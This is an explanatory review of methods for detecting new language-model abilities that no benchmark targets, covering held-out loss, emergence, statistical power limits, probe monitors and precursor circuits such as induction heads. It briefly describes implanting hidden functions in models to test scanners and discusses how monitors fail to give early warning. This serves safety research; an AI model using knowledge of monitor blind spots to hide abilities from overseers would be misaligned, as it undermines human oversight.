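# Detecting new AI abilities that no benchmark was built to test

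## What it means to detect an ability nobody tested for

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what a new model can do mostly by running it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score covers only the tasks in the benchmark, so if a model has gained an ability that nobody wrote a task for, the scores don't show it, and the developer may first hear of it from a user. "Ability" here means a kind of task that a model can do with some reasonable prompt, with some reasonable tools, or after light further training.

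Researchers have therefore looked for ability-agnostic signals, which they can measure without first naming an ability to look for. One is how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Others come from the numbers inside the network, from how quickly a model learns a new task, or from a sudden change in its overall rate of improvement. People and other models can also explore a model without a list of tasks.

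Calls for such tools go back at least to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that the limits of early machine-learning models were often easy to know, since a model that learned from pictures of handwritten digits could do little more than classify handwritten digits. By contrast, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, though nobody had explicitly taught it to. Hendrycks and colleagues urged large research groups to scan their models for "potential and as yet unobserved capabilities", and suggested that it might even be possible to predict what a model can do from its weights alone (the adjustable numbers that make up the network). They also proposed testing the scanning tools by implanting a hidden function in a model and checking whether the tools find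 it.

A few months later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explained in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* why a model's overall progress gives little warning of particular abilities. As developers add computing power, data and parameters, a model's average error at predicting text falls along a smooth, predictable curve, but performance on a single task may not follow that curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write, so performance on it can rise sharply while the average barely changes. Ganguli and colleagues added that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to type an input that requires them.

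### How developers train and measure a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token based on the tokens so far. Training begins with a long stage called pretraining. Starting with random weights, the developer runs the model on a very large body of text, compares its predictions with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that developers specify only the learning procedure and find out afterwards what the model can do.

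The measure of success in pretraining is the loss. If a model gave the true next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A probability of one tenth costs 2.30 nats. Averaging over a text of T tokens gives

loss = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token xₜ in light of the tokens before it. Held-out loss is this average on text that the developer kept out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorising. Perplexity is the exponential of held-out loss. A loss of 2 nats, for instance, is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among seven or so tokens.

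Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that if a model gives a token probability p, an encoder can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, and anyone with the same model can decode it. A model with lower loss therefore compresses the text into a smaller file, and training a predictor is the same as training a compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) builds on this equivalence to argue that AI developers should adopt perplexity as a shared metric. OpenAI, where Pachocki is chief scientist, published its own figures alongside the argument. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on one fixed set of held-out data from the company's own code.

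Pretraining is only the first stage of training. In fine-tuning, a developer continues training the model on a smaller, more selective set of examples to improve it at some task or change its manner. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that at the AI company Anthropic, this later stage is where models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, so an ability learned there would not change it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that leaving out this later training misses "at least half the picture", and adds that companies split text into tokens differently, which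 makes their scores hard to compare.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, so researchers can compare the model before and after a stretch of training. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training is over.

### Three events that look alike from outside

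Suppose a company's model fails at some task in March and passes in June. The obvious explanation is that further training changed the model's weights, giving it an ability that no prompt would have elicited from the March version.

It is also possible that the March version had the ability but nobody had found how to bring it out. Elicitation means using prompting, tools or training to make a model show an ability it has. CSET's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which can make models much better at mathematics with no further training. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) found a gap between having an ability and showing it in image-generating models during training. For a long stretch of training, ordinary prompts failed to produce certain unfamiliar kinds of image. The researchers could produce these images consistently much sooner, from as early as 6,000 training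 steps, by adjusting the models' internal representations directly or by exaggerating the prompts. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) concludes from work of this sort that different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning expose different fractions of what a model can do.

The ability may also have grown slowly the whole time, with the test beginning to register it only in June. A test of addition that counts only fully correct sums gives no credit to a model that gets most of the digits right, so steady progress can look like a jump. Researchers dispute how much of what is called emergence comes from this kind of scoring, and they have not settled on a definition of the term. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed a tighter definition of "emergent" among the field's needs, because the usual one arguably makes an abrupt improvement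 necessary for emergence but not sufficient.

A detector ought to respond differently depending on how the ability appeared. If the model gained it between two checkpoints, comparing their weights, activations or held-out loss might show it. If the ability grew slowly, the same comparison should have shown a small change at every step, but a detector tuned to sudden breaks may never fire. If a user finds a new prompt that brings out the ability in an old model, the model itself hasn't changed, so a detector that compares checkpoints would correctly report nothing, even though the discovery would still surprise a safety team. Only a method that looks for latent abilities, such as light fine-tuning or open-ended probing, could have helped.

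### What people want from a detector

At a minimum, a detector should show that something has changed. Held-out loss can do this. Cotra and Denain, who work at the AI evaluator METR, report that loss on OpenAI's dataset has fallen far faster since early 2026 than in the years before, a change that anyone who sees the curve will notice.

The curve does not show what the new ability is. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale. This matters a good deal to a safety team, because a model that has become better at French verse calls for a different response from one that has become better at breaking into computers. Hendrycks and colleagues asked for something similar from anomaly detectors, the tools that flag unusual inputs or behaviour in a running system. Organisations that manage dangerous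 technology well, such as nuclear plants and air traffic control, need a possible explanation for each anomaly and a way to tell negligible nuisances from potential hazards.

The last requirement is that the alarm come before the ability matters, meaning before the model is released or before someone uses the ability to do harm. A method can meet one of these requirements and fail badly on another. A tester who finds an ability by chance while exploring a model can identify it immediately, but won't know how long the model has had it. A jump in loss halfway through training may come early enough to act on, but give the developer no indication of where to look.

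### Keeping score

Most detectors produce a number and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold that someone has to choose. Sensitivity is the share of new abilities of a given size that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is how often it raises an alarm when no new ability has appeared. Lead time is the amount of training or calendar time between the alarm and the ability's appearance in behaviour.

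Take a developer who compares each checkpoint with the one before it, 210 comparisons in all. Say that a new ability arose in 10 of them and in none of the other 200. With invented figures, the results at two thresholds might be these:

| Threshold | Hits (of 10) | False alarms (of 200) | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Hits before the ability showed in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 2 | 50% | 1% | 1 |
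| Low | 9 | 20 | 90% | 10% | 4 |

The low threshold raises more real alarms, but 20 of its 29 alarms are false, against 2 of 7 for the high one. Uneventful checkpoints far outnumber eventful ones, so even a modest false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that this can lead to alarm fatigue, in which operators stop paying attention. The low threshold does give earlier warning of a gradually rising signal, which crosses it sooner. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a miss would do and how much work an investigation takes. The developer has to choose before seeing the results, because someone who chooses afterwards can pick the threshold that makes the detector look best, and those figures will not hold up on the next model.

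The table also assumes that we know which abilities truly appeared, but in practice nobody does. As CSET notes, evaluations can generally show that a capability is present but cannot show that it is absent, so an apparent false alarm may be a real ability that no one has managed to elicit yet. The proposal to implant functions on purpose is appealing because the experimenter knows which ability was planted and can measure sensitivity properly. The false alarm rate stays a little uncertain even then, because the supposedly clean model used for comparison may have undiscovered abilities of its own.

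Good detection can fall far short of useful warning, as De Negri, Sartori and colleagues showed in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (November 2026). They studied a simpler problem than detecting new abilities, in which a language model falls into a loop and repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They took three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Apertus, Llama and Mistral), sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, and marked the exact token at which each loop began. Their monitors were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of a model's activations at each token and convert it into a score between 0 and 1. They set each threshold on one batch of data, at the lowest value that kept alarms to 5% of healthy responses, and kept it fixed for the test. The false alarm rates on the main test data were between 4.5% and 5.6%, so the 5% limit carried over well.

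Nearly every monitor scored very well on AUROC, the usual measure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On Apertus, the best probes scored above 0.999. So did a rule that looks only at length and fires on the last token of any response that hits the limit. This rule classifies finished responses almost perfectly, but it can't warn of a loop because it fires only after the loop has used all the available tokens.

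The monitors differed in how early they raised alarms. The basic probes, which read the model's own activations, caught nearly every loop on all three models. On Apertus, 66% of their first alarms came before the loop began, and the median alarm was 172 tokens early. On Llama, 59% came before, and the median was 137 tokens early. On Mistral, only 26% came before, and the median was 108 tokens late. De Negri and colleagues compared these figures with alarms at random positions, because a random alarm will sometimes precede the failure by luck. Random alarms came early 25% of the time on Apertus, 34% on Llama and 17% on Mistral, so the Mistral probe did only slightly better than chance. On two sources of prompts not used in training, the share of early alarms dropped to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral, though the probes still caught almost every loop eventually.

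The same problem has appeared in medicine. De Negri and colleagues cite an evaluation of a widely known hospital model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.87 across all its predictions, but 0.62 for those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47, no better than a coin toss, for those made before clinicians had ordered the first tests or treatment. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

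This way of scoring carries over to new abilities more easily than the probes do. De Negri and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds of labelled loops per model, and no such collection exists for an ability that nobody has named. It is also harder to say when a new ability begins. De Negri and colleagues caution that even for loops, the measured lead depends on where one says the loop begins. In the image models of *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, special methods could draw out the ability before ordinary prompts could. An alarm at step 7,000 would have been late if the ability began at the first of these points, and early if it began at the second.

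## What theory says an overall signal can reveal

Held-out loss averages prediction error over all the tokens in the test text, so a developer can measure it without first choosing an ability to test. But an ability that matters for only a few tokens barely changes the average.

### How a rare ability gets lost in the average

Divide the test text into kinds, such as French verse, Python code and chess notation. If kind k makes up a fraction fₖ of the tokens and the model's average loss on it is Lₖ, the overall loss is

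L = Σ fₖ Lₖ.

Suppose a new model differs from the old one in a single ability. The ability matters for a fraction f of the tokens and lowers the loss on each of them by d nats. The overall loss then falls by f × d.

To see this drop, the developer runs both models on the same text and averages the difference in loss at each token. The differences are noisy, because the new model will do a little better on one token and a little worse on the next for no interesting reason. If their standard deviation is s, the average over N tokens has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of s/√N. For the drop to stand z standard errors clear of zero, the developer needs

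N = (z s / (f d))².

If an ability matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by one nat, the model gives each of them about 2.7 times its earlier probability. With s = 1 and z = 3, detecting the ability takes N = (3 / 0.00001)², or 90 billion tokens. If the developer knew which tokens to look at, f would be 1 and nine tokens would be enough.

Part of this gap comes from rarity alone, since the developer would have to go through about 900,000 tokens of ordinary text to find nine relevant ones. The remaining factor of 100,000 is noise from the irrelevant tokens, each of which adds its own random difference to the average. Because f is squared in the formula, an ability ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much text:

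| Share of tokens that use the ability | Drop in overall loss (nats) | Test tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 90,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 900 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 90 billion |

These figures are rough. With exactly N tokens, the expected drop equals the threshold, so the measured drop will fall below it half the time by chance, and sensitivity is only 50%. Reaching 90% in the last row would take about 183 billion tokens. Neighbouring tokens are also correlated, so a text holds less independent evidence than its length suggests, and nine tokens are too few for this kind of calculation. However, s is smaller when the two models are nearly identical. It might be 0.1 for checkpoints saved close together, which would reduce the requirement from 90 billion tokens to 900 million.

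### Noise that more text cannot remove

A large developer could run a model on 90 billion tokens, given that pretraining runs now use trillions. But if the developer trained the same model twice, with different random starting weights and the data in a different order, the two copies would end up with slightly different losses. With more test text, the developer could measure each copy's loss more precisely, but still couldn't tell whether the difference between them reflects a new ability or random variation between training runs.

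In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five copies of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports smaller figures, between 0.0002 and 0.0032 nats depending on the training settings, for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text. Even the lowest figure is about twenty times the drop in the last row of the table.

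These figures imply a limit on the smallest effect that a comparison of two runs can detect. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. If an effect must reach three standard deviations to stand out, a one-nat ability must matter for about one token in 1,100 at the lowest figure, and about one in 29 at 0.008. Training each model several times and averaging the results would lower this limit.

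*Loopback Transformer* (2026) shows how small differences in loss can mislead. It compares a new network design with the standard one in three pairs of runs at 191 million parameters. The new design's loss was 0.0047 nats lower in the first pair, 0.0011 higher in the second and 0.0064 lower in the third, so a researcher who had run only the second pair would have thought the new design slightly worse. At 374 million parameters, the new design's loss was 0.023 nats lower in one pair and 0.026 lower in another.

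All of these models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones may vary less. Two checkpoints from a single run also differ less by chance, because they share their starting weights and data order. But loss falls between checkpoints as the model improves at everything, so the developer needs a forecast to judge whether it fell more than expected, and the forecast has its own errors. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) fits formulas to the losses of smaller models to forecast the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 0.0174 nats with a widely used formula and 0.0056 with a newer one. Forecasting the next checkpoint should be easier than forecasting a larger model, but the smaller of these errors is still 560 times the drop in loss from our one-in-100,000 ability.

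### Jumps in ability under a smooth curve

A small change in loss can matter because it may come with a large change in what the model can do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases where this seemed to happen. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested.

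Wei and colleagues also plotted scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against perplexity on Wikipedia text. As in the plot against computing power, scores stayed near chance until perplexity had fallen far enough. They cautioned that perplexity and computing power moved together in the models they used but might not in future ones. Model size was also not the only factor, since a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where two models more than twice its size did not.

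Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and that a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, the score is about

accuracy ≈ pᴸ.

With a ten-token answer and p = 0.7, the model gets 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of answers exactly right. At p = 0.9 it gets 35%, so a user would see it go from almost always failing to succeeding about a third of the time. If p is also the probability the model gives to each correct token, its loss on those tokens falls by only 0.25 nats, from 0.36 to 0.11. By the dilution formula, with f at one in 100,000, the developer would need about 1.4 trillion tokens of mixed text to notice that drop.

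Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not independent, but the formula fits the published curves fairly well. They tested it on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the jump became a steady improvement. When they used more test problems, they found that even the small models got some answers exactly right. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities people had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a rule that gave credit only when the model ranked the correct option first.

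Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still flat. They doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where an answer has no parts. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that scoring only the model's top option also imposes a threshold. For one model family, LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. They claimed that some reported cases of emergent abilities came from the analysis, but did not claim that models cannot have such abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

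For someone trying to detect an unnamed ability, the dispute matters less than it first seems. Schaeffer and colleagues could show steady progress at four-digit addition because they had four-digit addition problems to score. A developer who watches only the overall loss sees neither a sudden jump in one ability nor the steady progress beneath it, and a smooth loss curve doesn't show which task is about to become possible. One hypothesis is that models learn thousands of separate skills one at a time, which could still produce a smooth curve. Wei and colleagues note that we probably don't know all the tasks that models can already do from a prompt.

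Prediction is hard even when the task is known. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how predictability is lost on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of models. On a set of hard science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of all the listed options, only 40% of questions exceeded that threshold, and the share was lower still for accuracy. Predictability falls because these scores also depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model's probability for the correct option might rise from 0.10 to 0.20 while its probability for a tempting wrong one rises from 0.05 to 0.30. The model would then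 miss a question it used to get right, even though its loss on the correct answer improved. The Brier score did not restore predictability. A smooth score can therefore remove an apparent jump and still leave a developer unable to forecast individual results.

### Equal loss, different abilities

In the cases so far, the loss changed too little to notice. Two models can also have practically the same loss but different abilities. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained such models on artificial text to fill in a missing token. They generated the sentences from a random grammar, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach, 3.196 nats. To compare what the models had learned, they trained a linear classifier on each one's internal representations to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure.

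They trained one model normally and another of the same size with an extra objective intended to damage its usefulness on later tasks while leaving its loss alone. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. The normal model's representations gave 89.9% accuracy on the first task and 49.2% on the second, while the damaged model's gave 83.1% and 42.3%. A lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the best possible loss by construction, did worse than both models, with 71.2% and 39.7%.

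Models with almost the same loss can differ in accuracy even when nobody has sabotaged their training. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising when they continued ordinary training after the loss had levelled off, and that larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the dataset. They argue that training drifts toward "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and that flat solutions carry over better to other tasks. They prove that this drift occurs in a simplified form of training with very small steps, assuming that the best solutions form a smooth, connected surface.

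A toy language of brackets shows why models with the same loss can differ in ability. Each sentence has as many opening brackets as closing ones, and the model must guess one hidden bracket. A network can do this by counting, or by using a large set of random features that amount to memorising the sentences. Both methods predict the hidden bracket perfectly, but only counting helps when the next task is to measure how unbalanced an arbitrary string is.

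If two models give the same probabilities on every test input, no statistic that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them. A developer would have to look inside the models, train them further or try them on different inputs. It is less clear how often two models match this way in practice. Liu and colleagues could reach the lowest possible loss only on simplified data, and they write that reaching it on real text is currently too expensive. Models trained on real text can still lower their loss, so they may differ in loss where the models in that study did not.

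Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a different limit, using the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Suppose a model can correctly copy any initial portion of some infinitely long string, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly with a loss at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If the model is completely certain on the first string, its loss on these wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer.

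The proof starts from the fact that flipping one bit in a very long input barely changes the model's output probabilities. The model therefore goes on copying the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit may be large, but it is averaged over the whole string. If the model gave the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, the mistake would add 6.9 nats to the total loss, or 0.0069 nats per token in a string of 1,000 tokens. This is the dilution problem again, with f equal to one over the length of the string. For the same reason, a later model that learned to copy the flipped bit would barely improve its average loss.

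The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with the usual ways of encoding a token's position. It assumes that the model always outputs its most likely token and never gives any token zero probability. It guarantees that such strings exist, but not that they are common. Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small model trained on copying and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

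Even without any long strings, loss can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one, because it depends on confidence as well as accuracy. On a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.50 nats. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 has a higher loss, 0.69 nats, because each of its rare mistakes adds so much to the loss.

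Veličković and colleagues checked how often this happens by training a model to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 bits, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so lower loss nearly always meant a better model. On 128-bit strings the correlation was 0.31, so higher loss was weakly associated with higher accuracy, and the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst losses. Loss is therefore a more reliable guide on text like the training text than on unfamiliar inputs, where an ability that nobody tested for may well first appear.

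### Why no test is sensitive to everything

A cleverer statistic than the average might respond to any change at all. Statisticians have long studied a similar problem, called goodness-of-fit testing, where they decide whether a sample came from a given distribution without specifying how else it might have arisen. Here the given distribution would be the old model's behaviour, and the alternatives would be all the ways a new model could differ from it. Statisticians call a test's sensitivity its power.

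Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved that every such test has good power against only a limited set of alternatives. Think of each independent way of departing from the given distribution as a direction at right angles to the others. Let α be the test's false alarm rate, and let K be the size of the departure, in standard errors of the best test for that particular direction. Then, adding over all directions,

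Σ (power − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the test, so a statistician can choose how to distribute power among the directions but cannot raise the total above this limit.

With α at 5% and K at 3, a one-sided test aimed at the right direction catches the change 91% of the time. The right-hand side of the inequality is about 385. If this total is spread evenly over 100,000 directions, the power in each is at most 11%, not much better than the 5% achieved by raising alarms at random.

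The limit applies to faint changes. More data makes the same change stand out more, which raises K. The right-hand side grows so fast with K that at K = 4 the limit no longer rules out good power in all 100,000 directions. Janssen's theorem also covers only independent samples in a particular mathematical model, so for language models it is a guide rather than an exact bound.

Even a test regarded as general detects some kinds of departure better than others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of observations below each value with the expected share, and uses the largest gap. With enough data it will detect any fixed departure, but Janssen reports that it is mainly sensitive to shifts in the median. Janssen advises learning which departures a test detects best and choosing a test that suits the priorities of the experiment.

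Held-out loss is better suited to detecting an improvement spread evenly over all text than a narrow one. In the example with 90 billion tokens, the overall average improves by three standard errors, while the 900,000 relevant tokens alone would improve by about 950. To look for narrow abilities, a developer could split the text into 100,000 equal slices and test each one. A threshold of three standard errors would then produce about 135 false alarms every time, and keeping the chance of even one near 5% would require a threshold of about 4.9. If the ability filled one slice exactly, 24 tokens from that slice would be enough to reach this threshold. Testing 24 tokens from every slice would take 2.4 million tokens, compared with 90 billion for the plain average.

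The saving depends on having a slice that matches the ability, and someone has to choose the slices before knowing what the ability is. If the ability could affect any mixture of slices, it is harder to detect. Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, showed that for tests designed to do as well as possible in the worst case over d directions, the smallest detectable departure grows in proportion to d to the power ¼. With 10,000 directions, the departure would have to be roughly ten times as large as with one, or the developer would need about a hundred times as much data. Some abilities may not line up with the slices at all. Skill at spotting arithmetic slips, for instance, might matter for one token in 100,000 in every topic, so slicing the text by topic would leave the dilution as bad as before.

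## Experiments on small models whose coming ability is known

As an ability forms, it may cause detectable changes inside the network even if it is too narrow to show in the overall loss. Researchers have looked for such changes by training small models on tasks they know the models will learn suddenly, which lets them check whether an internal measure changes before performance does.

### Progress hidden behind a flat curve

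One such task is sparse parity. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends on whether k particular bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The network must learn from examples which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. A guess that includes only two of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance, so accuracy doesn't show whether the network is getting closer.

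Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of small network on this task. In nearly all of them the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. For a simplified network with k of at least 3, they proved that the error stays above 49% for almost all the time before the network succeeds, where guessing gives 50%.

Two findings suggest that the networks were making hidden progress before they succeeded, rather than searching at random until they hit on the right bits. With random search, some runs would have succeeded almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that shared their starting weights also took similar times to succeed, even when they saw different examples.

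To detect progress that the loss did not show, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. Each weight moves partly at random and partly in a steady direction, and the steady part is larger for weights on the relevant bits. Steady movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows with the square root of that number. For example, if a weight moves steadily by 0.01 per step and randomly by 1, the random movement is ten times the steady movement after 100 steps, equal to it after 10,000 and a tenth of it after a million. The measure rose while the loss was flat, and it looked different in networks trained on pure noise. They did not set an alarm threshold for the measure, so it has no false alarm rate or lead time.

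Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a different kind of delay called grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new examples right. They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but did well on the others only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

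Nanda's team took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotation. It represents a number a by cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which place a on a circle, and it combines the two numbers' angles to get the angle of their sum. It does this for five values of k, called the key frequencies. From this they built two measures:

- Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output at the key frequencies, so it shows how well the rotation method would do alone.
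- Excluded loss removes those parts and tests the network on its training pairs, so it shows how well the network would do by memory.

Excluded loss began to rise at about epoch 1,400, which meant the network was starting to rely on rotation. The ordinary test loss did not drop until about epoch 9,400. The rotation method had formed gradually over the 8,000 epochs in between, and the sudden improvement in test loss came when the network lost its memorised answers.

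Nobody could have used the 8,000-epoch lead, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. A researcher watching at epoch 1,400 would not have known which parts of the output to keep or remove. Nanda and colleagues also write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

### Locating a break in a language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied English rather than arithmetic, training BERT, a model that fills in hidden words. Like other Transformers, BERT contains attention heads, which determine how much the processing of one token draws on each of the others. Some heads come to specialise in grammar, for instance by linking a verb to its object.

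Chen's team measured this internal structure by treating a head's strongest link from each word as a guess at the word's grammatical parent and counting how often the guess was right. They measured the outward ability with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score.

To date a sudden change in either measure, they used the formula

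break(f, Δ) = the t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f(t) is the measure at training step t. The formula compares the gain over the next Δ steps with the gain over the last Δ steps. If a score is 52 at step 45,000, 53 at step 50,000 and 60 at step 55,000, the value at step 50,000 is 7 − 1 = 6. The break is wherever this value is highest.

In all three training runs, the internal structure appeared first and the grammatical ability followed. Both changes came during a steep fall in the overall loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Grammar affects a large share of all words, so in this case the new ability did show up in the average loss. When Chen and colleagues penalised the attention pattern throughout training, the more complex grammatical abilities did not appear. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because it shows that the model needed the structure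 to gain those abilities.

The formula is better at locating past breaks than at giving early warning. Because it uses f(t + Δ), a researcher who sets Δ to 5,000 steps learns of a break at least 5,000 steps late, and that delay could take up most of the time between the structure forming and the ability appearing. The formula also finds the sharpest bend in any curve, however gentle, so a live monitor would also need a threshold for sharpness.

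### Induction heads

Researchers know more about the precursors of induction heads than about those of almost any other ability. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B when A appears again. This lets the model complete an unfamiliar surname when its first half appears for the second time.

The mechanism needs attention heads in two successive layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head in the later layer attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token at that position. The previous-token head is the precursor circuit, because the induction head has no marks to match until the previous-token head forms.

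*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how induction heads form within a short window of training. It compares a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the heads formed. The model became worse at predicting a token that broke an earlier pattern, which would offset some of its average improvement.

The timing is surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fed models a random sequence twice and measured how much each token in the second copy attended to the token that had followed it in the first. They estimated that induction heads form after about

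e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

weight updates, where B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The predicted and observed timings had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

The equation may not hold for very different training data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that, in a simplified task, the time needed grows with the square of the sequence length, whereas the equation of Aoyama and colleagues gives fewer updates for longer sequences. Their equation also gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it cannot be used to predict which of those runs will gain the ability first.

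### A separate forecast for each run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested whether the precursor circuit could be used to answer that question. Howe trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. The training text was an artificial language in which each token influenced the next and some passages repeated. Howe counted the ability as present once a model's advantage at predicting repeated random sequences reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. The alarm fired earlier, when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10.

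The alarm preceded the ability in all 30 runs. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before it, or about 15% of the training needed to reach the ability. The runs gained the ability in almost the same order as their alarms went off, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match).

A simple threshold on training loss, which Howe chose in hindsight to perform as well as possible, achieved the same correlation. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it fired after the ability had appeared. Like the length rule that De Negri and colleagues tested on repetition loops, it scored well by detecting an event that was already happening.

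Howe then turned each alarm into an interval, starting with a single predicted time 975 steps after the alarm. To set the interval's width, Howe used split-conformal calibration, which uses the prediction errors in 15 of the runs to estimate how wide an interval must be to contain the true time in 90% of cases. The resulting intervals were 300 steps wide and contained the true time in all 15 of the other runs. With so few runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 82%.

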